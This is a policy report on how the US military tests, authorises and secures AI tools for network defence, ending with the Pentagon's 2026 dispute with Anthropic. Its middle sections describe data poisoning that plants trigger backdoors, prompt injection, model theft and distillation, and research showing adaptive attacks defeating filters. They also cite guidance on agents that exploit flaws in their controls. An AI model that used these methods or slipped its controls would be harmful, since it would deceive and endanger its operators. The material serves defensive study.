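2. Developer tests. The company trains its model on one set of data, tunes it on a second and measures it on a third, which it shares with the government's testers. Government staff also observe the company's cyber tests.
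3. Independent tests. Government testers use a fourth set of data, which the company never sees and which includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs. Otherwise the company could train its model, even by accident, to pass the exam. The testers also check whether ordinary operators can predict what the tool will do and notice when it misbehaves.
4. Friendly attack. A team playing the enemy breaks into a test network to see whether the tool notices. It also attacks the tool itself, for instance with inputs designed to fool the model. In a "purple team" test, attackers and defenders cooperate to learn more in the time they have.
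5. Authorization to operate. An official reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk of connecting the tool. Cyber tests must come before every such decision, and the official must receive all the current results.
6. Monitoring. Operators watch for drift, meaning that the traffic on the network no longer resembles the data the model learned from. They should be able to go back to an earlier version. A new software release, a changed component or a new method of attack calls for a fresh assessment.

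The authorization concerns only security. A secure tool can still miss half of all intrusions, so the official's signature is not evidence that the tool detects intrusions well.

The rules also have a large gap, which affects the tools that officials are most eager to field. The 2024 manual, as issued, does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, because procedures for testing them were not mature. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing likewise leaves generative AI to later editions. Testers have detailed instructions if the laptop tool is a classifier that learned from labelled alerts, but if it relies on a language model, as many AI agents do, they can test its security under the 2026 manual but have no settled procedure for measuring how well it works.

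The Pentagon's AI office has filled some of the gap. In a May 2024 announcement, CDAO (2024) described a set of AI testing frameworks that cover the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who work with it, and its performance in operations. Its guides are for working testers, many of whom are not AI specialists. According to a slide in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the aim is to help testers without AI expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". That is realistic, given how few AI specialists the test ranges have, but some of the strangest AI failures probably fall in the remaining 10 to 20%.

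### Assurance cases

Testers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is right for the task. Suppose the specification for the laptop tool defined a takeover as the presence of hostile software. The tool might find such software every time and pass verification. It would fail validation, because intruders such as Volt Typhoon sign in with stolen passwords and may leave no hostile software to find. (AI engineers also call the data on which they tune a model "validation" data, which is a different use of the word.)

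After testing, someone must decide whether to approve the system. An assurance case supports that decision with a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about the system. The Pentagon's developmental test office defines it as an argument that a system is "sufficiently trustworthy" in a specific range of operational contexts (quoted in Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, considers assurance cases the best available basis for approving AI.

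A short assurance case for the laptop tool might claim that, until the end of March, version 4 can be allowed to isolate office laptops at one headquarters without a person's approval. The claim is limited to one version, one site and a fixed period because the evidence would not support a broader one. It rests on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
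| The tool acts only on office laptops | A mathematical proof about the program that checks its commands | The list of office laptops is out of date |
| It seldom isolates a healthy laptop | No wrong isolations in 30,000 recorded harmless alerts | The headquarters installs new software that behaves unusually |
| It recognises takeovers | No misses in 300 staged intrusions | Intruders use a method that nobody staged |
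| People can quickly correct its mistakes | Staff reconnected laptops within ten minutes in a drill | The drill was by day and the mistake happens at night |

The last column is the most useful after approval, because the unit can use it to decide what to watch. Writing the case down also exposes missing steps, such as a reason to think the staged intrusions resemble real ones. Intelligence on likely attackers' methods might provide that reason.

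But people can also use an assurance case to write down at length what they already believed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had an assurance case about safety, called a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had missed serious dangers, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The best protection against this is a reviewer from outside the programme whose job is to find out why the claim might be false.

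### How much a clean test record proves

The table's figures of 300 and 30,000 trials come from the 3/*n* rule, which also applied to the Army's claim that none of its agents had strayed. After *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 such trials.

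A good tool can easily fail a test that allows no mistakes. Suppose the laptop tool wrongly isolates a laptop on 1 in 30,000 harmless alerts, a third of the error rate the requirement allows. It has only a 37% chance of handling 30,000 harmless alerts without a mistake. Testers can make a good tool less likely to fail by running a longer test and allowing a few mistakes.

| Mistakes allowed | Harmless alerts needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that this tool passes |
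|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 53% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 74% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 97% |

Harmless alerts are easy to collect. A network that produces 10,000 alerts a day will supply 170,000 in 17 days, and testers can replay the recordings as often as they like. But they have to check that the alerts are independent, because one badly written program can set off the same alert 5,000 times, which amounts to little more than one trial. They also have to check that the alerts are harmless, because an intruder might already have been on the network during the recording. This is one reason the 2026 manual suggests hunting for existing intrusions before a test begins.

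Testing with staged intrusions is slow. If an attack team can stage ten a day, it will need 30 days to stage 300. The Department of War memorandum of January 2026 allows at most 30 days between a model's public release and its use by the forces. At the same rate, the team would need more than eight years to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the attacks the tool will face in use, but an enemy has every reason to choose attacks that differ from them. Suppose the tool detects every intrusion except those that use one technique, which appears in 1 in 200 of the intrusions the testers sample from. There is a 22% chance that none of the 300 staged intrusions uses it. The testers would then report a miss rate below 1%, correctly, because the true rate for that mix of attacks is 0.5%. But an intruder who discovers the technique will use it every time,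 and the tool will miss every attack.

Testers can partly fix this by dividing the trials by technique. If they stage 30 intrusions with each of ten techniques and the system misses none, they can put the miss rate for any one technique below about 10%. This is a much weaker figure, but it is still useful if the enemy picks the worst of the ten. It doesn't cover untested techniques. Attack teams are valuable because they look for those instead of measuring an average, though if they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and the time they had.

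Replacing the model causes a different problem, since the 300 trials were of a model that the unit no longer runs. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that rapid changes of configuration make it harder to generalise from any particular test. Some of the old evidence can be saved through differential testing, one of the methods named in the 2024 manual, in which testers run two versions on the same cases and compare the outputs. On a yes-or-no decision, the new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two disagree. So

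new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement.

If the old version missed fewer than 1% of intrusions and the two versions disagree on 0.5% of them, the new version misses fewer than 1.5%. This upper limit rises with each replacement. After a year of monthly updates that each changed 0.5% of the answers, it would be 7%, far above the 1% requirement, and the unit would need to stage new intrusions long before then.

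The secret test data also become less useful the more they are used. If the company learns after each release which cases its tool failed, it will eventually train on them, deliberately or not. The 2024 manual therefore calls for the independent test set to grow over time, so someone has to keep paying for new cases.

### Faster and shared approvals

Authorizations in all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer, according to Courtney, so the forces cannot meet the 30-day target for new models through the normal process. An authorization may not carry over even within a single service. The Army assesses a tool once for its office networks and again for use in the field.

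Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, largely agreed with this criticism at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026. She called the department's risk management framework, which includes the authorization, "broken", "fragmented" and "static". She wants parts of the department to reuse each other's assessments, with shared stores of results and more automatic scanning of code. Senator Jacky Rosen supported faster approvals but warned that bad code could copy itself across the whole system before anyone caught it.

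Both have a point, because a service can generally inherit verification more safely than validation. A scan for known flaws in the laptop tool's code produces the same result for the Air Force and the Navy, so repeating it is a waste. But how often the tool wrongly isolates laptops could differ between the two services. A laptop on a ship may drop off the network for days and then reconnect by satellite, which a tool that the Air Force tested at a base in Ohio could flag as very suspicious.

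At present, the services often share neither testing standards nor evidence. According to Courtney, each service decides for itself how large a sample must be, which statistical methods are acceptable and which attacks a test should include. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force engine-failure prediction tool for ships' turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case.

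To speed up approval, he proposes three tiers. Low-risk office tools such as chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. Support tools that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review from the next service, and weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process. Matching the review to the risk is sensible, but in cyber defence the risk depends less on the type of tool than on which machines it can isolate, so it would be better to set the tier by what the tool has permission to do.

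Courtney also worries that operational tests and AI security rules are handled separately, so a tool could perform well in tests and still be defeated by a deliberate attack. The 2024 manual partly addresses this concern by requiring survivability tests to include data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model. But these requirements don't cover generative AI, which the manual excludes.

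In September 2026 new rules took effect for software written with AI's help, which may soon include most of the code in tools like this one. According to Harper, the rules treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". It must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety. Developers remain accountable for the code and must record the models and versions they used. Before an AI-enabled tool is deployed, officials must also confirm that it performs well enough, and they must keep measuring its performance afterwards.

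These are sound rules, and the record of versions will help testers find every program that a faulty model wrote. Human approval is the hardest rule to keep. If AI lets a team produce ten times as much code, its reviewers must read ten times as much, read less carefully, or delay the release, and their superiors have told them that delay is the greater danger.

### The cuts to the test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of the Pentagon's major programmes. The director's office works separately from the people who buy and build the systems, so it provides one of the few outside reviews that a large programme must undergo.

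On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support within a week. The office had 94 staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

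The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported how many civilian posts the testing office had authority to fill (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in the cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |

By January 2026 the office had recovered some of the posts, and the cyber assessment programme had nearly all of its posts back. The post count overstates the recovery, because the contractors had supplied much of the expertise. The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found several reasons for the drop, so the staff cuts do not fully explain it. Even so, there were about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post in January, up from 3.0 before the cuts.

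Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts might get weapons to the forces sooner but could remove a critical independent check (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, makes the related point that operational tests are designed to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. The critics fear that the Pentagon will keep checking weapons against their specifications, which testers call verification, but lose the tests of whether they are useful in combat, which testers call validation.

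Hegseth's complaint that testing was holding up modernisation had some support from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), which found that the department needed to update its test policies to better support modernisation. But a testing office can still be necessary when its policies are out of date. It is unknown whether the cuts have let more faulty systems through, and this will be hard to find out with fewer people looking for faults.

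For AI in cyber defence, the cuts may matter less than the limits of the office's remit. The law requires it to oversee major programmes, and a pilot worth a few million dollars, such as those in Project Griffin, would not normally be one. The Army's own test organisation could evaluate such a pilot's tool, but it belongs to the service that wants to buy it. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes too. It also noted that the office relies on a contractor's database for its digital test data, and suggested considering one that the department owns. This matters for AI because testers need the old results to compare a new model with an old one.

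### What Congress has required

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, adds duties that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. The most important one for testing is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), which directs the secretary to form a team under the head of the AI office by 1 June 2026. The team has a year to write a standard framework for assessing models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles, and the depth of each assessment should depend on how risky the use is. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

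A framework due in June 2027 could stop the services from ignoring one another's evidence, but Courtney notes that it will arrive too late for the seven lead projects that Hegseth started in January 2026. If new models keep arriving every month, the forces will have used more than a dozen of them before the framework arrives.

The definition of a "major" system may also leave out much of cyber defence. Among other conditions, a major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year. The laptop tool might have 30 operators who could use it to disconnect 20,000 people. Unless the department counts those 20,000 as users, the tool could be exempt from the assessment, even though its mistakes would affect far more people than mistakes by many chatbots that qualify.

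U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a policy on protecting AI systems, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring them. The department also had to review its existing practices and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August. According to Lawfare, another section of the act also directs intelligence agencies, including the NSA, to set testing standards for common uses of AI, based on risk.

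### What mathematical proof can add

Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, but a mathematical proof can cover all of it. In formal verification, an engineer states a property of the program mathematically, and a computer checks each step of a proof that the program has that property. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends such methods to complement testing.

Proofs suit the requirement that the laptop tool never touch any machine except an office laptop. Engineers can put a small program, called the gate, between the AI model and the network's controls. The gate compares the target of each command with a list of office laptops and blocks the command if the target is not on the list. If machine identifiers are 64 bits long, there are about 18 billion billion possible targets. Testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years, but a proof about the few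 lines of code that make the comparison covers every target.

For most software, such proofs have been too expensive. Experts took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which should bring the cost down. Suppose a model proves that a library (code that other programs reuse) cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program using it does one thing at a time. That would be valuable because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer.

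The proof would not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. If the library has bugs that break the property, someone must fix them before the property can be proved. A network that still runs the old version gets no protection from the proof, and the Pentagon is years behind on its updates.

The department could use a proof that Claude wrote even though it has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because anyone can run the checker and a proof that passes is valid whoever wrote it. People still need to read the statement of what the model proved, since a correct proof of the wrong property is useless. But that is usually much less work than reading all the code, so proofs could make the job easier for the human reviewers the September rules require.

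No proof of this kind can show that the AI model judges alerts correctly. Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of a takeover, but whether the person at the keyboard is the officer or a thief with the officer's password depends on facts outside the computer. Researchers can prove narrower claims about neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Each of those networks had 300 artificial neurons, while a language model may have billions of adjustable numbers. Even a proof that small changes to an alert never alter the model's verdict would not show that the verdict was right.

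The gate still helps where the statistics were weakest. Its proof covers every possible command, so it holds whatever inputs an enemy chooses and stays valid when the supplier replaces the model. Engineers could also add an hourly limit and prove that the gate enforces it. With a limit of 20, an intruder who completely fooled the model could make it cut off at most 20 laptops an hour and no servers, if the list was correct. Only tests can show how often the model will cut off healthy laptops within that limit.

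## How do officials plan to protect the AI itself from attack?

An AI tool that defends a network is also a program on that network, so intruders can attack it. US officials want to secure the models, their training data and the agents built on them, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies have published non-binding advice on how to do it. In published tests, safeguards that try to recognise an attack have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them, so strict limits on what the AI can do matter more.

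### Sutton's speech of July 2026

Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of war for cyber policy, said in a speech on 24 July 2026 that trustworthy AI depends on securing the models, the agents and the people who use them, and the data (*Remarks of Katherine Sutton*). Otherwise, she said, AI could become "a very dangerous blind spot" that turns the department's own intelligence and automated defences against it.

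The laptop tool from the last section, which isolates any office laptop that an intruder seems to have taken over, shows what she meant. An enemy who controlled the tool could make it ignore a real intruder, or use the permissions the Army had granted it to disconnect healthy laptops.

Sutton compared AI with the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the Pentagon began building in the 1970s because it needed precise locations. She said systems that give US forces such an advantage often become prime targets. AI and GPS can also fail in similar ways, though she didn't make that point. An enemy can jam a GPS receiver so that it shows no position, or feed it false signals so that it shows the wrong one. People soon notice a jammed receiver, just as they would notice a crashed alert filter. A corrupted filter that keeps producing plausible alerts is more dangerous because nobody knows it needs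 repair.

Sutton compared AI with the early internet to warn against adding security late, and she repeated the warning at another conference. "I just don't think we have that luxury with AI going forward", she said, according to CyberScoop's *DOD wants to integrate cyber in all operations*. But in July she wanted the department to buy tools within weeks or months instead of years, which leaves less time to build security in. She asked how autonomous cyber defence could protect systems reliably without "creating new risks inside", and left the question open.

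### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves. The alert filter learned from past alerts that people had labelled as real or false. An attacker who could change some of those labels could train it to discard alerts about one kind of intrusion.

Large models learn from public web data, which is easier for attackers to reach. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys a lapsed address controls the training data collected from it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) puts the cost of gaining enough control to poison such a dataset at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

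The NSA advises operators to look for poisoning by watching how fast a model's performance changes. A slow decline probably means drift, while an abrupt change more likely means an attack. This rule is reasonable for crude attacks, but a careful attacker would not trigger it. Poisoning that hid a single technique used in 1 in 200 intrusions would lower the filter's catch rate only from 90% to about 89.6%, and the attacker could save that technique for an important day.

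The main safeguard is to record where data came from and check that nobody has altered them. A data owner can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file and sign the hash. If anyone later changes the file, the hash no longer matches. This check can detect changes made to the filter's training data after signing, but it can't show that the labels were right when the owner signed. If an intruder had already changed the labels, the altered file would still pass the check.

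The NSA also recommends removing suspicious records before training and adding enough clean data to outnumber any poisoned records that remain. Adding clean data may not work for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The behaviour was simple, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a subtler one might take more documents. The NSA describes filtering the data for the largest models as "a best-effort endeavor".

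### Misleading inputs

An attacker can also change the model's input without altering the model, for instance by rewriting malware until a detector classifies it as harmless.

A defender may notice nothing when such an attack succeeds, because no alert appears. Failed attempts leave more traces. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises operators to watch for very frequent or repetitive inputs, which may mean someone is trying one variation after another. It also recommends checking inputs before they reach the model, testing the model against deliberate attacks after every modification, and limiting what the model's interface returns to the information the task needs. If a detector reported 61% suspicion and then 54%, attackers would know they were making progress. They would learn much less from a plain yes or no.

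These precautions don't protect against an attacker who practises elsewhere. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results. A unit that defends itself with a product anyone can buy should assume that attackers have already practised on it.

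Attackers cannot easily avoid the actions their goal requires. For example, someone who wants to steal 50 gigabytes of plans has to move 50 gigabytes of data. A detector that looks for these actions is therefore harder to mislead than one that looks for software resembling what past intruders used.

### Hidden instructions

Sutton's July speech covered poisoning, misleading inputs and copying, but not hidden instructions, which specialists call prompt injection. This attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can add text to that material can try to insert instructions of their own.

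In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre (ASD's ACSC), together with US, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, published guidance on AI agents called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It gives the example of an agent that monitors e-mail and downloads malicious software because of a phishing message. Agents that defend networks are especially exposed because they have to read what intruders leave behind.

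A defender might notice an agent doing something unrelated to its task, such as deleting firewall records while installing an update. The agencies recommend software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. But if hidden text makes the laptop tool isolate a healthy laptop, the log will show a trusted program taking a permitted action, just as it does when the tool works correctly.

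ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several safeguards:

- Filters look for malicious instructions in the text before the agent reads it.
- A second agent checks each new task against policy.
- A person approves any action that would do a lot of damage if it were wrong.
- Each agent has only the access that its task requires, and cannot write to its own logs.

The last of these is the most dependable because it still works after the attacker has fooled the model. The gate described in the previous section, a small program that blocks commands aimed at anything except office laptops, would protect a server whatever the hidden text contained. But it would not help if the hidden text caused the tool to ignore an intruder, because the tool would then issue no command to block. To cover that case, a unit needs a second detector that doesn't read the same text.

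### Stolen and copied models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An attacker who stole the weights of a military detector could test inputs on it in private, which would make it much easier to find ones that mislead it. Defenders might notice an unusual request for the weights or a very large transfer out of the network. The NSA's 2024 guidance recommends keeping weights in an isolated store that only a few people can open, and that none of them can open alone.

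Someone can copy a strong model without a break-in by asking it many questions and training a weaker model on the answers. This is called distillation, and companies do it legitimately with their own models. In September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

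One supplier, Anthropic, had already reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three of the six companies held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary busy customers.

AFCEA reports that the agencies advised US AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. The agencies also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers so that the copies turn out worse.

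Changing the AI's answers to suspicious accounts could be dangerous if a supplier did it to a military unit by mistake. A unit that opened an account and sent 10,000 alerts through it on the first day would show both warning signs. If the supplier then made the answers worse without telling the unit, the unit's alert filter would be corrupted, and the unit would find no attacker to explain it. Suppliers that use this safeguard should exempt military accounts, or at least warn their owners.

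For network defence, distillation is probably a less urgent threat than the theft of weights. Distillation gives a rival some of a general model's abilities, but it doesn't reveal how the military has adapted a model to its own networks. If the military starts from an open-weight model, attackers may not need to steal anything, because they can download the same model.

### The NSA and allied guidance

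The NSA's AI Security Center has helped write most of the US advice on these threats. It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, after the administration's new term for AI. The newest AI guidance on the NSA's public list in late November was the US standards institute NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the center wrote with NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

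| Guidance | Issued by | Mainly for | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA on deployment, April 2024 | NSA, CISA, FBI, and agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations running AI that someone else built | Inspect a model in a separate zone before using it, protect its weights, log its inputs and outputs, retest it after each update, and be able to go back to an earlier version |
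| NSA on data, May 2025 | The same agencies except Canada's | Organisations that use AI in daily operations | Ten practices, including tracing, signing and encrypting data and limiting who can reach them |
| ASD's ACSC on agents, May 2026 | The same agencies as in 2024 except the FBI | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Use agents only for low-risk tasks, limit their access and widen their freedom in stages |
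| NIST on incidents, October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Ten practices for containing agents, monitoring them, shutting them down and reporting incidents |

The October document adds little on the four threats because it covers agents that exceed their instructions on their own. Under its definition, an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden text is following instructions, so hidden text does not count as the main cause of a "control incident". Even so, NSA (2026) called the practices "particularly crucial" for people who protect national security systems. One of the practices, which is useful against any attacker, is to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws in them.

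All four documents are advice, but a contract or a department policy can make them binding. Congress ordered the Pentagon to adopt a policy by mid-June 2026 on securing its AI systems, and that policy would be the natural place to make the advice mandatory.

The Army's planned IRON system would then conflict with the 2026 agent guidance. That guidance, which the NSA helped to write, recommends that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". IRON would isolate machines by itself, and isolating a logistics server that is in use is not low-risk.

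On the day of Sutton's speech, Australia's ASD (2026) said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders, provided that their autonomy grows only as assurance matures. The Army's practice of approving agents task by task fits this advice quite well. It is harder to know when assurance is mature. ASD's ACSC and its partners concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

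### DARPA's research

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on the problem. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. GARD funded better defences against misleading inputs and poisoned data, and ways to test them. In December 2021 DARPA released several GARD products to the public: a virtual test bed, a library of attacks and defences, training materials, and more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to make image-recognition software see objects that aren't there. In 2024 the agency began passing GARD's tools to other parts of the Pentagon, including the AI office.

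These products help testers measure how easily they can fool a model. Despite the programme's name, they don't guarantee that a model can't be fooled. Much of the work also concerned images, where a tester can see that a printed pattern is not a person. A log entry that misleads a network detector is harder to recognise.

The current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a team of attackers to test military AI in realistic conditions. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the software that feeds the model. The plan was for about two years of work, with nine months of exercises on unmanned ground vehicles followed by nine months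 on drones. In February 2026 DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

SABER will help network defenders only indirectly. In answers to prospective bidders, DARPA (2025) said the exercises would not cover language models, which excludes most of the agents the Army is training. But Bastian's wider point applies to networks too, where an attacker might find it easier to switch off a sensor than to fool the model that reads its data.

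In describing SABER, DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the risks therefore "remain largely unknown". The threat could be smaller than laboratory results suggest, because a battlefield is messier and an attacker knows less about the target. It could also be larger, because real attackers can combine methods that researchers usually study one at a time.

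### Attackers who adapt

A fair test of a safeguard lets the attacker study it first, and safeguards have done poorly in such tests for years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences against images designed to mislead AI. Seven worked largely by making such images harder to find with attackers' usual methods, but the images still existed. The researchers designed attacks for these seven defences and defeated six completely and one partly.

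Attacks that use hidden instructions have followed the same pattern. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest attack that testers developed for that model did so in 81%. Later that year Milad Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 recent defences against hidden instructions and similar tricks, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates.

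Models have changed a great deal since then, and current ones may be much harder to hijack, so those percentages should not be applied to them. The more lasting lesson is that a defence's score against known attacks was a poor guide to how it would do against new ones. NIST therefore recommends competitions in which people attack real models and keep changing their methods. Andy Zou and colleagues described one such competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents, and over 60,000 succeeded. At that rate, about 3.3%, 21 independent attempts would more likely than not include a success.

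Defenders can also notice repeated attempts. If a unit logs every attempt its filters block, and a person investigates the first few, the attacker may not get 21 chances. This works only if the attacker has to practise on the unit's own system.

Attackers find it much harder to adapt to safeguards that do not depend on recognising an attack. Rewording hidden text will not get it past a correctly built gate, and altering a signed file will not make its hash match. Attackers will look for ways around both, for example by stealing the signing key or adding a server to the list of laptops, but these are familiar security problems with known remedies. A commander who hears that a filter blocks 99% of hidden instructions should ask whether the people who wrote the attacks had seen the filter first, and how many tries they had.

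## Can the military trust the companies that supply its models?

The safeguards against poisoned data and hidden instructions mainly target outsiders. A model's supplier does not need to break in, because it chose the training data and decides what goes into the next version. In 2026 the Pentagon decided it could not trust one supplier, Anthropic, and barred it. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was lawful. Most of the dangers officials cited exist with any supplier. The remedies they have tried protect better against a company that stops supplying its model than against a model that someone has corrupted.

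### The contract talks

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

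In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

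Testing could settle the argument about weapons, because testers can measure how often Claude picks the wrong target, and a later version might do well enough. The argument about surveillance is over whether the law is adequate, which can't be determined by testing.

Hegseth gave both the same reply, that elected leaders and not technology executives decide what the forces may do. The reply is strong on surveillance, because a software company has no special standing to judge the law. It is weaker on reliability, because a model's maker may know its faults better than anyone, and armies normally listen when a manufacturer states the maximum load of a crane. But the crane's maker only gives a warning, and a commander can exceed the load in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted its limits in the contract.

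### The break in February 2026

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, whose military software used Claude, whether the model had played a part. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, saw it as a threat to the military's access to the model. Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight".

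Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

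The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for that ban.

Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael e-mailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk the same day.

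### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain security act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
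| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

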